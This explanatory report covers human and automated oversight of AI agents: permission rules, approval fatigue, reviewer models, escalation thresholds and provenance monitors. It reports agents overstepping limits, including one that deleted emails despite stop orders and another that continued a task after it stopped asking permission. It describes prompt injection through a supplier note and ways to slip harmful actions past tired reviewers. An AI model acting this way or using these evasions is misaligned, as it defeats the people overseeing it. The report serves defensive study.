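They want developers to group related actions so that reviewers can judge them together, and to make reviewers think at important moments, for example by having them record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. They think employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, and not let anyone who gains from approval act as a reviewer. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems built to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring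 reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

They argue for these measures but did not test them as a package. The heart-sound trial is evidence against one of them, since recording a judgement first did not stop participants from following a failing AI. The trial did not examine breaks, planted errors or better information, so it doesn't rule them out.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. This difference matters because a careless approval can have immediate consequences. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This claim is harder to assess. Experienced users do change how they oversee agents, but the available figures don't show whether they oversee them better.

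Mitchell and colleagues would also specify in advance what an agent may do without approval, so that reviewers can save their attention for decisions that need it. The two sides disagree about how far better design can restore people's judgement in the decisions that remain. Mitchell and colleagues' point about lost skills also applies to rule approval, since clerks who see only escalated refunds may forget what an ordinary one looks like. To prevent this kind of loss, they recommend regular practice without AI.

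### When individual review works

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept a malicious change. The maintainer, who decides which outside contributions go into the program, refused. One refusal can't establish how often people reject harmful requests, but it shows why individual review is worth keeping, since a person can reject something that nobody thought to prohibit.

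Maintainers also tend to work in better conditions than someone approving an agent's tool calls. They can read the proposed change itself, review it when they have time, and reject it without delaying a task of their own. The evidence on fatigue and bias suggests that each of these conditions matters, as does the number of requests.

A reviewer who gets fewer requests can give each one more attention, but the rule has to send the right ones. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong, and a rule sends 80 refunds to a clerk, including 8 of the wrong ones. If the clerk catches 90% of the wrong refunds in this short queue, the retailer stops about seven of the ten. A clerk who reviewed all 1,000 would need to catch more than 72% of the wrong refunds to do better. These figures are invented. The actual result depends on how many bad actions the rule lets through and how much attention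 people lose in the longer queue.

The retailer could estimate the clerk's catch rate by planting wrong refunds, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, as long as the software blocks the payment if the clerk approves one. The retailer would need to plant a fair number, because if a clerk caught 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Reviewers also need information from sources other than the agent. A refund clerk should see the customer's message and the payment record as well as the agent's explanation, which may be fluent but wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so more text may not help. Independent evidence isn't always enough, since participants in the heart-sound trial had the recordings. Schlicker and colleagues therefore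 suggest that hospitals and developers monitor a system's errors across many cases instead of relying on each doctor to notice that it has become less accurate.

Finally, reviewers need time to investigate and the authority to refuse. Clerks who are measured by how many refunds they clear have a reason to allow doubtful ones. The agent also has to comply with the refusal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests, his coding agent stopped asking but carried on with the task, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. Brandwine says that telling the agent why it was refused gives much better results.

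## How a rule is written and applied to an agent's action

A rule limits an agent only if a program can check each tool call against the rule and block the calls it doesn't allow. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to spell out things that a clerk would take for granted.

### The parts of a rule

With an end date and an owner added, the retailer's refund rule might read, in plain words:

*Until 31 March 2027, the refund agent may pay a refund without approval if it is under $50, goes to the original card and is for an item bought in the past 30 days. It may never refund more than the customer paid. A clerk decides on all other refunds. The head of customer service owns this rule.*

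| Part | In the refund rule |
|---|---|
| Who may act | The refund agent |
| What it may do, and to what | Pay a refund on a customer's order |
| Conditions | Original card; bought in the past 30 days |
| Limits | Under $50; never more than the customer paid |
| Answer | Allow, never or ask |
| Until when | 31 March 2027 |
| Owner | The head of customer service |

If the managers left out the first part, the retailer's marketing agent could pay refunds too. The end date makes somebody reread the rule, and a clerk can tell the owner when the rule gives odd results.

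AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how such a rule looks in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A Cedar rule names who is acting, the action and the thing acted on, then lists conditions. A simplified version of the refund rule could look like this:

```
ALLOW  refund-agent  pay_refund  order
  when amount < 50
   and destination = original card
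   and days_since_purchase <= 30
   and today <= 2027-03-31

NEVER  any-agent  pay_refund  order
  when refunded_so_far + amount > price_paid

ASK    in every other case
```

The NEVER rule also stops duplicate payments. If the retailer refunded a $32 kettle yesterday, a second refund would take the total refunded above the price, so the software blocks it.

Writing the rule in this form also exposes vague terms. The managers have to decide whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, and whether "what the customer paid" includes postage. They also have to decide where the software gets its values. It should read the price from the order records because the agent could report it wrongly.

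AWS's example covers renewals of food assistance in the United States. One rule lets an agent approve a renewal if the software has detected no change in income and the model's confidence is at least 0.92. Another forbids approval if income has changed, and the case then goes to a caseworker. Cedar's "forbid" therefore works here as "ask", because the agent may not approve the renewal alone but a person still can. Both conditions depend on earlier judgements, and the software can miss a change in income or the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

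A condition can also have no effect. HiveMQ, whose software connects agents to industrial equipment, lets customers set confidence thresholds. But HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* warns that a threshold does nothing for agents that follow fixed logic, because they produce no confidence score.

Users who create rules by clicking can easily overlook when those rules expire. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same project, while approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic offers to save a rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow.

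### When rules conflict, and when none applies

Several rules can match the same action, so the software needs an order of precedence. One common order is "never", then "ask", then "allow", so the most restrictive matching rule applies. Anthropic's Claude Code uses this order, as does a prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, checks "allow" before "ask" in its agent tools. HiveMQ applies the most specific setting, so a setting for a single action overrides one for a stage of the agent's work, which overrides the agent's general default.

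The choice changes what happens to ordinary refunds:

| Rules that both match | Most restrictive first | Never, allow, ask | Most specific first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about electronics; allow cables under $10 | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Allow anything under $50; ask about headphones | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| Never refund gift cards; allow gift cards within an hour of purchase | Never | Never | Allow |

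Putting the most restrictive answer first is the safest choice when several people write rules, because nobody can weaken a "never" by adding an "allow". But this also blocks legitimate exceptions, so to allow gift card refunds within an hour of purchase, the retailer would have to rewrite the "never" rule to cover only older purchases. Ordering rules by specificity makes exceptions easy to add, but it also lets anyone who can write a narrow rule override a broad prohibition.

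The software also needs a default for actions that no rule covers. Yan's prototype sends these to a person, as it does when its classifier fails or reports low confidence. In HiveMQ, a new agent runs every action without approval until the customer changes the setting. Suppose the retailer gives its agent a new tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. Yan's default would send the first credit to a clerk for approval, while HiveMQ's would let the agent issue credits from the first day.

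Asking by default helps only with actions that match no rule. Suppose the retailer starts selling gift cards, which the managers hadn't considered when they wrote the refund rule. A $40 refund on a card that the customer has already spent meets every condition of the rule, so the software pays it. HiveMQ advises customers to judge an action by the widest effect it can have, not the typical one, and to add a condition that sends cases with wide effects to a person.

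### From tool call to outcome

In Yan's prototype, rules apply through a proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools from many services. A refund would go through it as follows:

1. The agent asks which tools are available. The proxy sees the list, and a language model labels each tool from its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. The proxy stores the labels.
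2. The agent issues a tool call to pay a $32 refund.
3. The proxy intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system and looks up the tool's labels, which include "spend".
4. It finds the rules for those labels and picks the most restrictive answer.
5. It forwards the call, holds it for a person or blocks it.

The labels describe consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting, as well as how sensitive the data is and whether the action affects anyone besides the user. One rule on spending can therefore cover refunds, store credit and courier bookings, whatever their tools are called. But the proxy labels the tool without reading each call's details, so a $32 refund and a $480 refund get the same label. To apply the $50 limit, the retailer needs a second check on the amount, like the conditions in the formal rule.

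Commercial systems add further checks. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer's own checks run first, followed by the "never" rules, which block a call even if the user has turned off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a developer's check can refuse a call but can't override a "never" rule.

Checks on a call's text have a different weakness. Claude Code matches its command rules against a command's wording, but a differently worded command can run the same program. Anthropic therefore cautions that such a rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program. Where a restriction must hold, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks a program can reach. When Claude Code can't parse a command, it asks the user.

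### An instruction in the prompt is not a rule

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The agent started deleting messages anyway. Over three minutes Yue asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

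According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit within what the model can process. The shortened version left out her instruction. She had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked well, and she later called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test couldn't reveal the problem.

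Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed quotes an academic who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. In the screenshot that Willison reproduced, one command targets everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep. Yue is also the only source for the explanation of the cause.

Her instruction and her messages telling the agent to stop were part of the conversation, so they worked only if the model read and followed them. An "ask" rule for deletions, enforced by a separate program, would have survived compaction because the program checks each call whether or not the rule is still in the model's context. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

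Instructions are still useful alongside rules. An agent told not to delete anything will probably attempt fewer deletions, so a person will have fewer requests to refuse. The retailer can also use the prompt for preferences that are hard to write as conditions, such as offering an exchange before a refund.

### How reliably software matches tools to rules

Enforcement works only if the software recognises what a tool does. To test whether a language model could do this, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each of the 120 and mostly agreed. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then tested the model on the other 100.

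The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69% of these unseen tools. It got the main label right for 90%, including some where it added or missed a secondary label. The 69% figure matters more for rules because a secondary label can determine whether a rule applies. Suppose a tool updates a customer's record and then emails the customer. If the model labels it "modify" and misses "send", a rule against sending messages will not stop it.

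Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to a person cut the misses from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. This step caught few of the mistakes because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. It gave ten clear tools the same labels every time. The proxy stores the model's first answer, which makes the outcome consistent but also preserves any error in that answer.

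These figures count tools rather than actions, and an agent might call a mislabelled tool a thousand times a day or never. Yan picked hard examples on purpose, so the error rate on everyday tools could be lower. But the figures leave out tools that do something their descriptions don't mention, because the people who labelled the tools read only the descriptions and Yan did not test misleading ones. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

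A retailer with a dozen tools can avoid most of this problem by having a person label each tool. Yan did much the same in a separate experiment on how people use such rules, in which a researcher checked the labels beforehand. Automatic labelling is more useful for an agent that finds new tools while it works, but then nobody has checked a tool's labels before the agent first calls it.

### Rules that need judgement

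Some rules contain words that ordinary software can't evaluate. The retailer might want to refund postage only if the customer's complaint is "reasonable". It could replace the word with a measurable condition, such as a delivery more than five days late, but that would exclude a customer whose parcel arrived on time but soaking wet. It could instead send every such request to a clerk, or have a second AI model read the complaint and apply the rule.

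Users' requests to agents are often just as vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent prepared to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. When another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The rule "allow deletions the user asked for" doesn't settle either case, because somebody still has to decide what the user asked for.

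In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether an action can go ahead. Fixed rules run first and allow actions such as reading files. Edits within the project also skip the second model. Auto mode ignores users' own "allow" rules if they are broad enough to let any program run. The second model reviews the remaining actions in two stages. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model looks again and reasons before deciding. It compares the action with more than 20 standard prohibitions, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for.

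The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something, and it keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page. But it also leaves the reviewer with less information. For example, if the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

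If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Companies can also add prohibitions that the reviewer must never waive, even if a user asks, according to Anthropic.

This arrangement can catch mismatches that a fixed rule would miss. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer blocked the action. A rule that simply permitted the agent to grant access would have allowed it.

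Published error rates for the reviewer vary widely with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

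Anthropic published the first four figures, although Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed the attacks in the fourth test. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. That figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

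The 81% comes from a stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The researchers put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Some misses happened because fixed rules let the action through before the reviewer saw it, but even among the types of action that go to the reviewer, the miss rate was 70%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked about 20% of permitted actions. The test was far harder than ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it shows that those figures don't carry over to tasks where it is hard to tell what the user has permitted.

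Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a model's error rate should be compared with theirs. In a study with paid testers, Anthropic replaced a permission prompt partway through the session with one showing a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But they may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

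Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its test results are for coding, so a retailer that wanted a model to judge whether complaints were reasonable would have to measure the model's error rate on its own refunds.

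### When every step is allowed

A rule applied to one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. The simplest case is an amount split into parts. A customer returns four items from one order, each worth $45, and the agent refunds them one by one. Each refund is under $50, so the software allows all four, and the retailer pays out $180 without a clerk seeing any of the refunds. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the agent might handle each item as a separate task.

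The retailer can prevent it by applying the limit to a running total. The first condition in the formal rule would change from "amount < 50" to:

refunds already paid on this order + this refund < 50

The first $45 refund still runs automatically. The second would bring the total to $90, so it goes to a clerk. The managers have to choose whether to total refunds by order or by customer. A total for each order misses a customer who returns one item from each of four orders, while a total for each customer sends more honest refunds to clerks. The software also has to reserve an amount before paying it. Otherwise two agents working on the same order could both read a total of zero and both pay.

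A rule based on totals doesn't help when the harm depends on where information came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

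Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, the evidence is in the tool call itself. Neither a rule nor a person can detect a cumulative violation from the last call alone, so adding an approval prompt doesn't solve the problem.

Their remedy is a monitor that records what the agent's tools do, without relying on the agent's account of it. When the agent writes a file, the monitor attaches a history of everything the agent used to make it, so the history of report.csv includes the invoice rows. The monitor is deliberately cautious and counts a source even if none of its text ended up in the file. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restriction and returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that part of the history is missing.

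Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. They ran two small language models as agents through 120 attacks each. The gate reduced the share of attacks in which the agent carried out a forbidden action from 43.3% to 5.0% for the first model and from 48% to 6% for the second. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the gate.

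In a separate test with the first agent, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. This is the clearest evidence here that checking actions one at a time is not enough. However, all the attacks were variations on 24 templates, and much more capable agents might work in ways that are harder for the monitor to follow.

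The same records can help a person decide. Hossain and colleagues' approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and states the combined effect of the agent's steps, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. They compared it with three other screens in a study of 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time |
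|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with the extra information. The gain from arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of these screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and a clerk who almost never sees an unsafe request might read less carefully than the participants did.

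The monitor also depends on a complete record of what the agent does. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of the records, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and blocking every "unknown" case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. They suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. For example, if a retailer's agent passes customer data through an outside courier's system, the retailer might have no record of what happened there, and a clerk would have to find out before allowing the next message.

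## Which actions go to a person, and how the rest are checked

Reviewing an action is worthwhile when the harm the review prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. A retailer can use this rule to set a threshold for which of its agent's refunds a person reviews, although the estimates this requires are hard to make. The retailer also has to decide how many of the remaining refunds to audit.

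### Working out a threshold

Suppose the agent wants to pay a $200 refund. Let p be the chance that the refund is wrong, L the loss if the retailer pays it anyway, d the chance that a clerk catches a wrong refund, and c the cost of the review. If the refund runs automatically, the expected loss is p × L. If a clerk reviews it, the retailer pays c and still loses L when the refund is wrong and the clerk misses it, for an expected cost of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

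p × L × d > c

Say the retailer would lose the full $200, the clerk catches 80% of wrong refunds, and a review costs $2 (four minutes at $30 an hour). The clerk should then review any such refund with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong. Out of 1,000 refunds at exactly that risk, 12.5 would be wrong on average. The clerk would stop ten of them and save $2,000, which is what the 1,000 reviews would cost.

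*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces a simpler version of this condition to 1977. That version assumes the reviewer catches every error, so review is worthwhile when p exceeds c ÷ L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) also accounts for errors that remain after review. If the reviewer misses a fixed share of errors, Lonkar's condition is the same as the one above. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no test on real documents or reviewers.

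The formula can also set the refund amount above which a person should review. If 5% of refunds are wrong, whatever their size, review is worth its cost for refunds above $50. If only 1% are wrong, that threshold rises to $250. The retailer's $50 limit therefore suits an agent with a 5% error rate, and a more accurate agent would justify a higher limit.

### What the formula leaves out

Clerks sometimes refuse refunds that the retailer owes. Let f be the chance that a clerk refuses a good refund and W the cost of doing so, such as a second call or a lost customer. Review then pays when

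p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × W

If each wrongful refusal costs $30, the threshold rises from 1.25% to about 1.6% when the clerk refuses 2% of good refunds, and to about 3.1% when the clerk refuses 10% of them.

Review can make decisions worse overall. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines an AI system that uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Without review, the system was right on 92.7% of days. When simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy decided the days escalated to them, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With 95% accuracy, it rose to 93.6%. The AI was already right on about 93% of the escalated days, so review helped only if the reviewers were right more often than that.

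Some mistakes can also be more harmful than others. The same study's main example treats missing a dangerously warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to a person when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance is above 33%. A retailer whose agent can turn customers down would need a separate threshold for refusals.

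The value of c depends on how busy the clerks are, because every review delays the requests behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models work that passes through a human bottleneck and finds that the threshold should rise as the bottleneck gets more congested. If the clerks have time for only 80 reviews a day, the retailer can rank refunds by p × L × d − c and send them the top 80, which is how Yu and colleagues handle a fixed number of reviews. A $400 refund with a 3% chance of being wrong would go ahead of a $100 refund with an 8% chance.

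The clerk's catch rate, d, can also change. If tiredness cuts it from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles to 2.5%. Lowering the threshold sends the clerk more refunds to check, and the longer queue can cause tiredness, so the clerk may catch fewer wrong refunds overall.

### A simulation of reviewers who tire

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect for coding agents. Turan collected 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The actions include installing an unfamiliar software package, a deletion command hidden in encoded text, and harmless commands that look alarming.

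A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others. Turan chose these costs for its decisions:

| Turan's label | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

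With these penalties and a reviewer who never errs, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty. On this set, the guard separates dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that it can catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. The result also depends on the penalties, since allowing an action that should be blocked is penalized 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation.

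Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

catch rate = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

A dangerous action can now get through because the guard allows it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. In the simulation, the fewest dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates 64% to 72% of all actions:

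| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data. Turan acknowledges that the curve's steep fall largely produces the result. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh and never recovers after a break. Turan alone supplied the labels that define which actions are dangerous. Three AI personas, told to act as cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded reviewers, agreed only moderately on labels for the same actions. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

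The 64% to 72% range is therefore not a target for other systems. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking, whereas only a small share of a retailer's refunds are wrong. Turan also limits the argument to judgements without an objective answer. A clerk can often check a refund against the order records, so the retailer could measure how often clerks and the agent are wrong. The more useful point is that d depends on how much a guard escalates, which fits what surveys and tests of permission prompts suggest about real users. Review capacity also matters more than the exact escalation rate in these results. Raising capacity from 10 reviews to 50 cuts the danger let through at the best rate by 34 percentage points, while choosing the best rate over full escalation cuts it by 13 to 17 points.

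An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25 reviews. With 50 harmless actions ahead of it, the malicious one got past the reviewer 40% of the time under a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, and never under one that escalated 26%. The lower escalation rate only delayed the attack, which succeeded roughly 80% of the time against both guards by about 250 harmless actions. In the retailer's case, a fraudster could send dozens of odd but honest-looking requests before the fraudulent one.

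### Actions that nobody can undo

A threshold based on averages works for refunds because the retailer pays many of them and can absorb the occasional loss. Suppose the agent can also email the whole customer list, and one wrong message, such as a false product recall, would cost $50,000. With the same clerk, review saves more than it costs if the chance of a mistake is above 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Nobody could show that the agent is that reliable, because the test would require about 60,000 messages in a row without a mistake. An audit the next day wouldn't help much, because customers would already have read the message.

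It makes sense to send every irreversible action to a person, and there may be few of them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model judged that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would need approval for about eight. But the model judged each call in isolation and couldn't always tell whether it was real or part of a test.

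Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes according to what it would take to recover from them. The examples here apply their classes to the retailer:

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Run | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Run, then notify | Editing a private note, with the old version saved |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or run within an approved budget | Booking a courier with a $5 cancellation fee |
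| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Paying a refund that only the customer can return |
| Irreversible | Never run without a person | Emailing the customer list |

Waghmare and Sufi's system assumes that any call it doesn't recognise is irreversible. It also distinguishes undoing an action from restoring what was there before. An action counts as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, an agent or user has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When they tested file recovery, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased work somebody had added later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because reverting a file doesn't withdraw a release that people have already downloaded.

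Sorting actions this way still takes judgement. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the system's draft classifications, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The reviewed classifications matched the drafts in only 75 cases, and most of the other 73 moved to a stricter class.

Sorting actions by reversibility also ignores their size. Under the table, a clerk would have to approve every refund, even one for $5, although a review at that size costs more than it saves unless half the refunds are wrong. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend their classes to replace limits on amounts or severity. The retailer could let small refunds go through without approval within a daily budget and keep requiring approval for actions that are both hard to undo and expensive.

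### Comparing the triggers

Amount and reversibility are two common triggers for escalation. Others are novelty, meaning that a case looks unlike earlier ones, and the agent's own confidence. Each of them helps to estimate a different part of the formula:

| Trigger | What it helps to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The loss, L | Ignores how likely an error is |
| Reversibility | How much of L the retailer could recover | Depends on judgement and on the circumstances |
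| Novelty | Whether past error rates still apply | Can send everything to a person |
| Stated confidence | The chance of error, p | Needs checking against results |

Limits on amounts are the easiest to enforce because software can read the amount from the payment request, but customers can easily work around a limit once they learn it.

Novelty checks are most useful when an agent starts work somewhere new. Yu and colleagues moved their river predictor to ten other measuring stations, with a check that flagged any day whose weather and river data looked unlike the training data. It flagged every day at every station, which amounts to per-action approval. That was reasonable, since the predictor was wrong on 34% to 83% of days there, and with perfect reviewers it was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. If the retailer expanded into a new country, it could start by having clerks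 approve every action, then use their decisions to set a threshold for that country. Novelty checks miss cases that look ordinary but now mean something different, such as a standard complaint that fraudsters have learned to copy.

Stated confidence comes closest to measuring p directly, but models differ in how they use it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models predict outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. They gave the models an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when that estimate was about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B still leaned towards escalating when it was close to 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

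Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Telling one small model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Letting it reason at length as well raised this to 79%. After further training on how to weigh wrong answers against escalations, it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. A model can therefore learn to apply a threshold more easily than it can learn how often it is wrong. The tests did not include the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

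An agent's confidence is also more informative at the end of a task than midway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents working on long research tasks to state their confidence at every step. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had the higher final confidence about 85% of the time. Halfway through, none of the measures they tried did better than 60%, where 50% is chance. The agents often switched lines of search, so their early confidence referred to work they later dropped. A retailer could use an agent's confidence to screen a finished refund proposal, but would learn little from it while the agent is still investigating.

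*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even final scores are better for ranking cases than as probabilities. If audits find that 4% of the refunds the agent scored at 99% confidence are wrong, the retailer should set p at 4%. Combining more signals doesn't necessarily help. Yu and colleagues' estimator, which combined six groups of signals, ranked the river predictor's errors slightly better than confidence alone, but the resulting decisions cost more.

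Waghmare and Sufi used recorded agent runs to compare several triggers for sending an action to a person for review. In 29 attacks, they could identify the action that did the harm. Escalating only high-severity actions would have stopped 9 of these attacks, and escalating every action that changes something would have stopped 18. A third trigger, which also depended on whether data could leak out after the agent had read it, would have stopped all 29. It needed 1,904 approvals across 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 for the second trigger and 1,087 for the first. All 11 extra catches came from counting web requests as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other attacks. The recordings also came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old.

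Most systems will need several triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple combination that escalates an action if the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Each added trigger produces more approval requests. Four unrelated triggers that each flag 5% of refunds would together flag about 18.5%, or 185 a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises converting escalation percentages into the number of cases people will have to handle.

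### Checking the actions that ran automatically

Clerks' decisions on escalated refunds provide no information about the refunds they never saw. Prove AI points out a similar gap in the records, which include a name, a time and a reason for each escalated case but only a note that the rule was met for each automatic one. An inspector who samples only the escalated cases will find them in good order and learn little about the rest.

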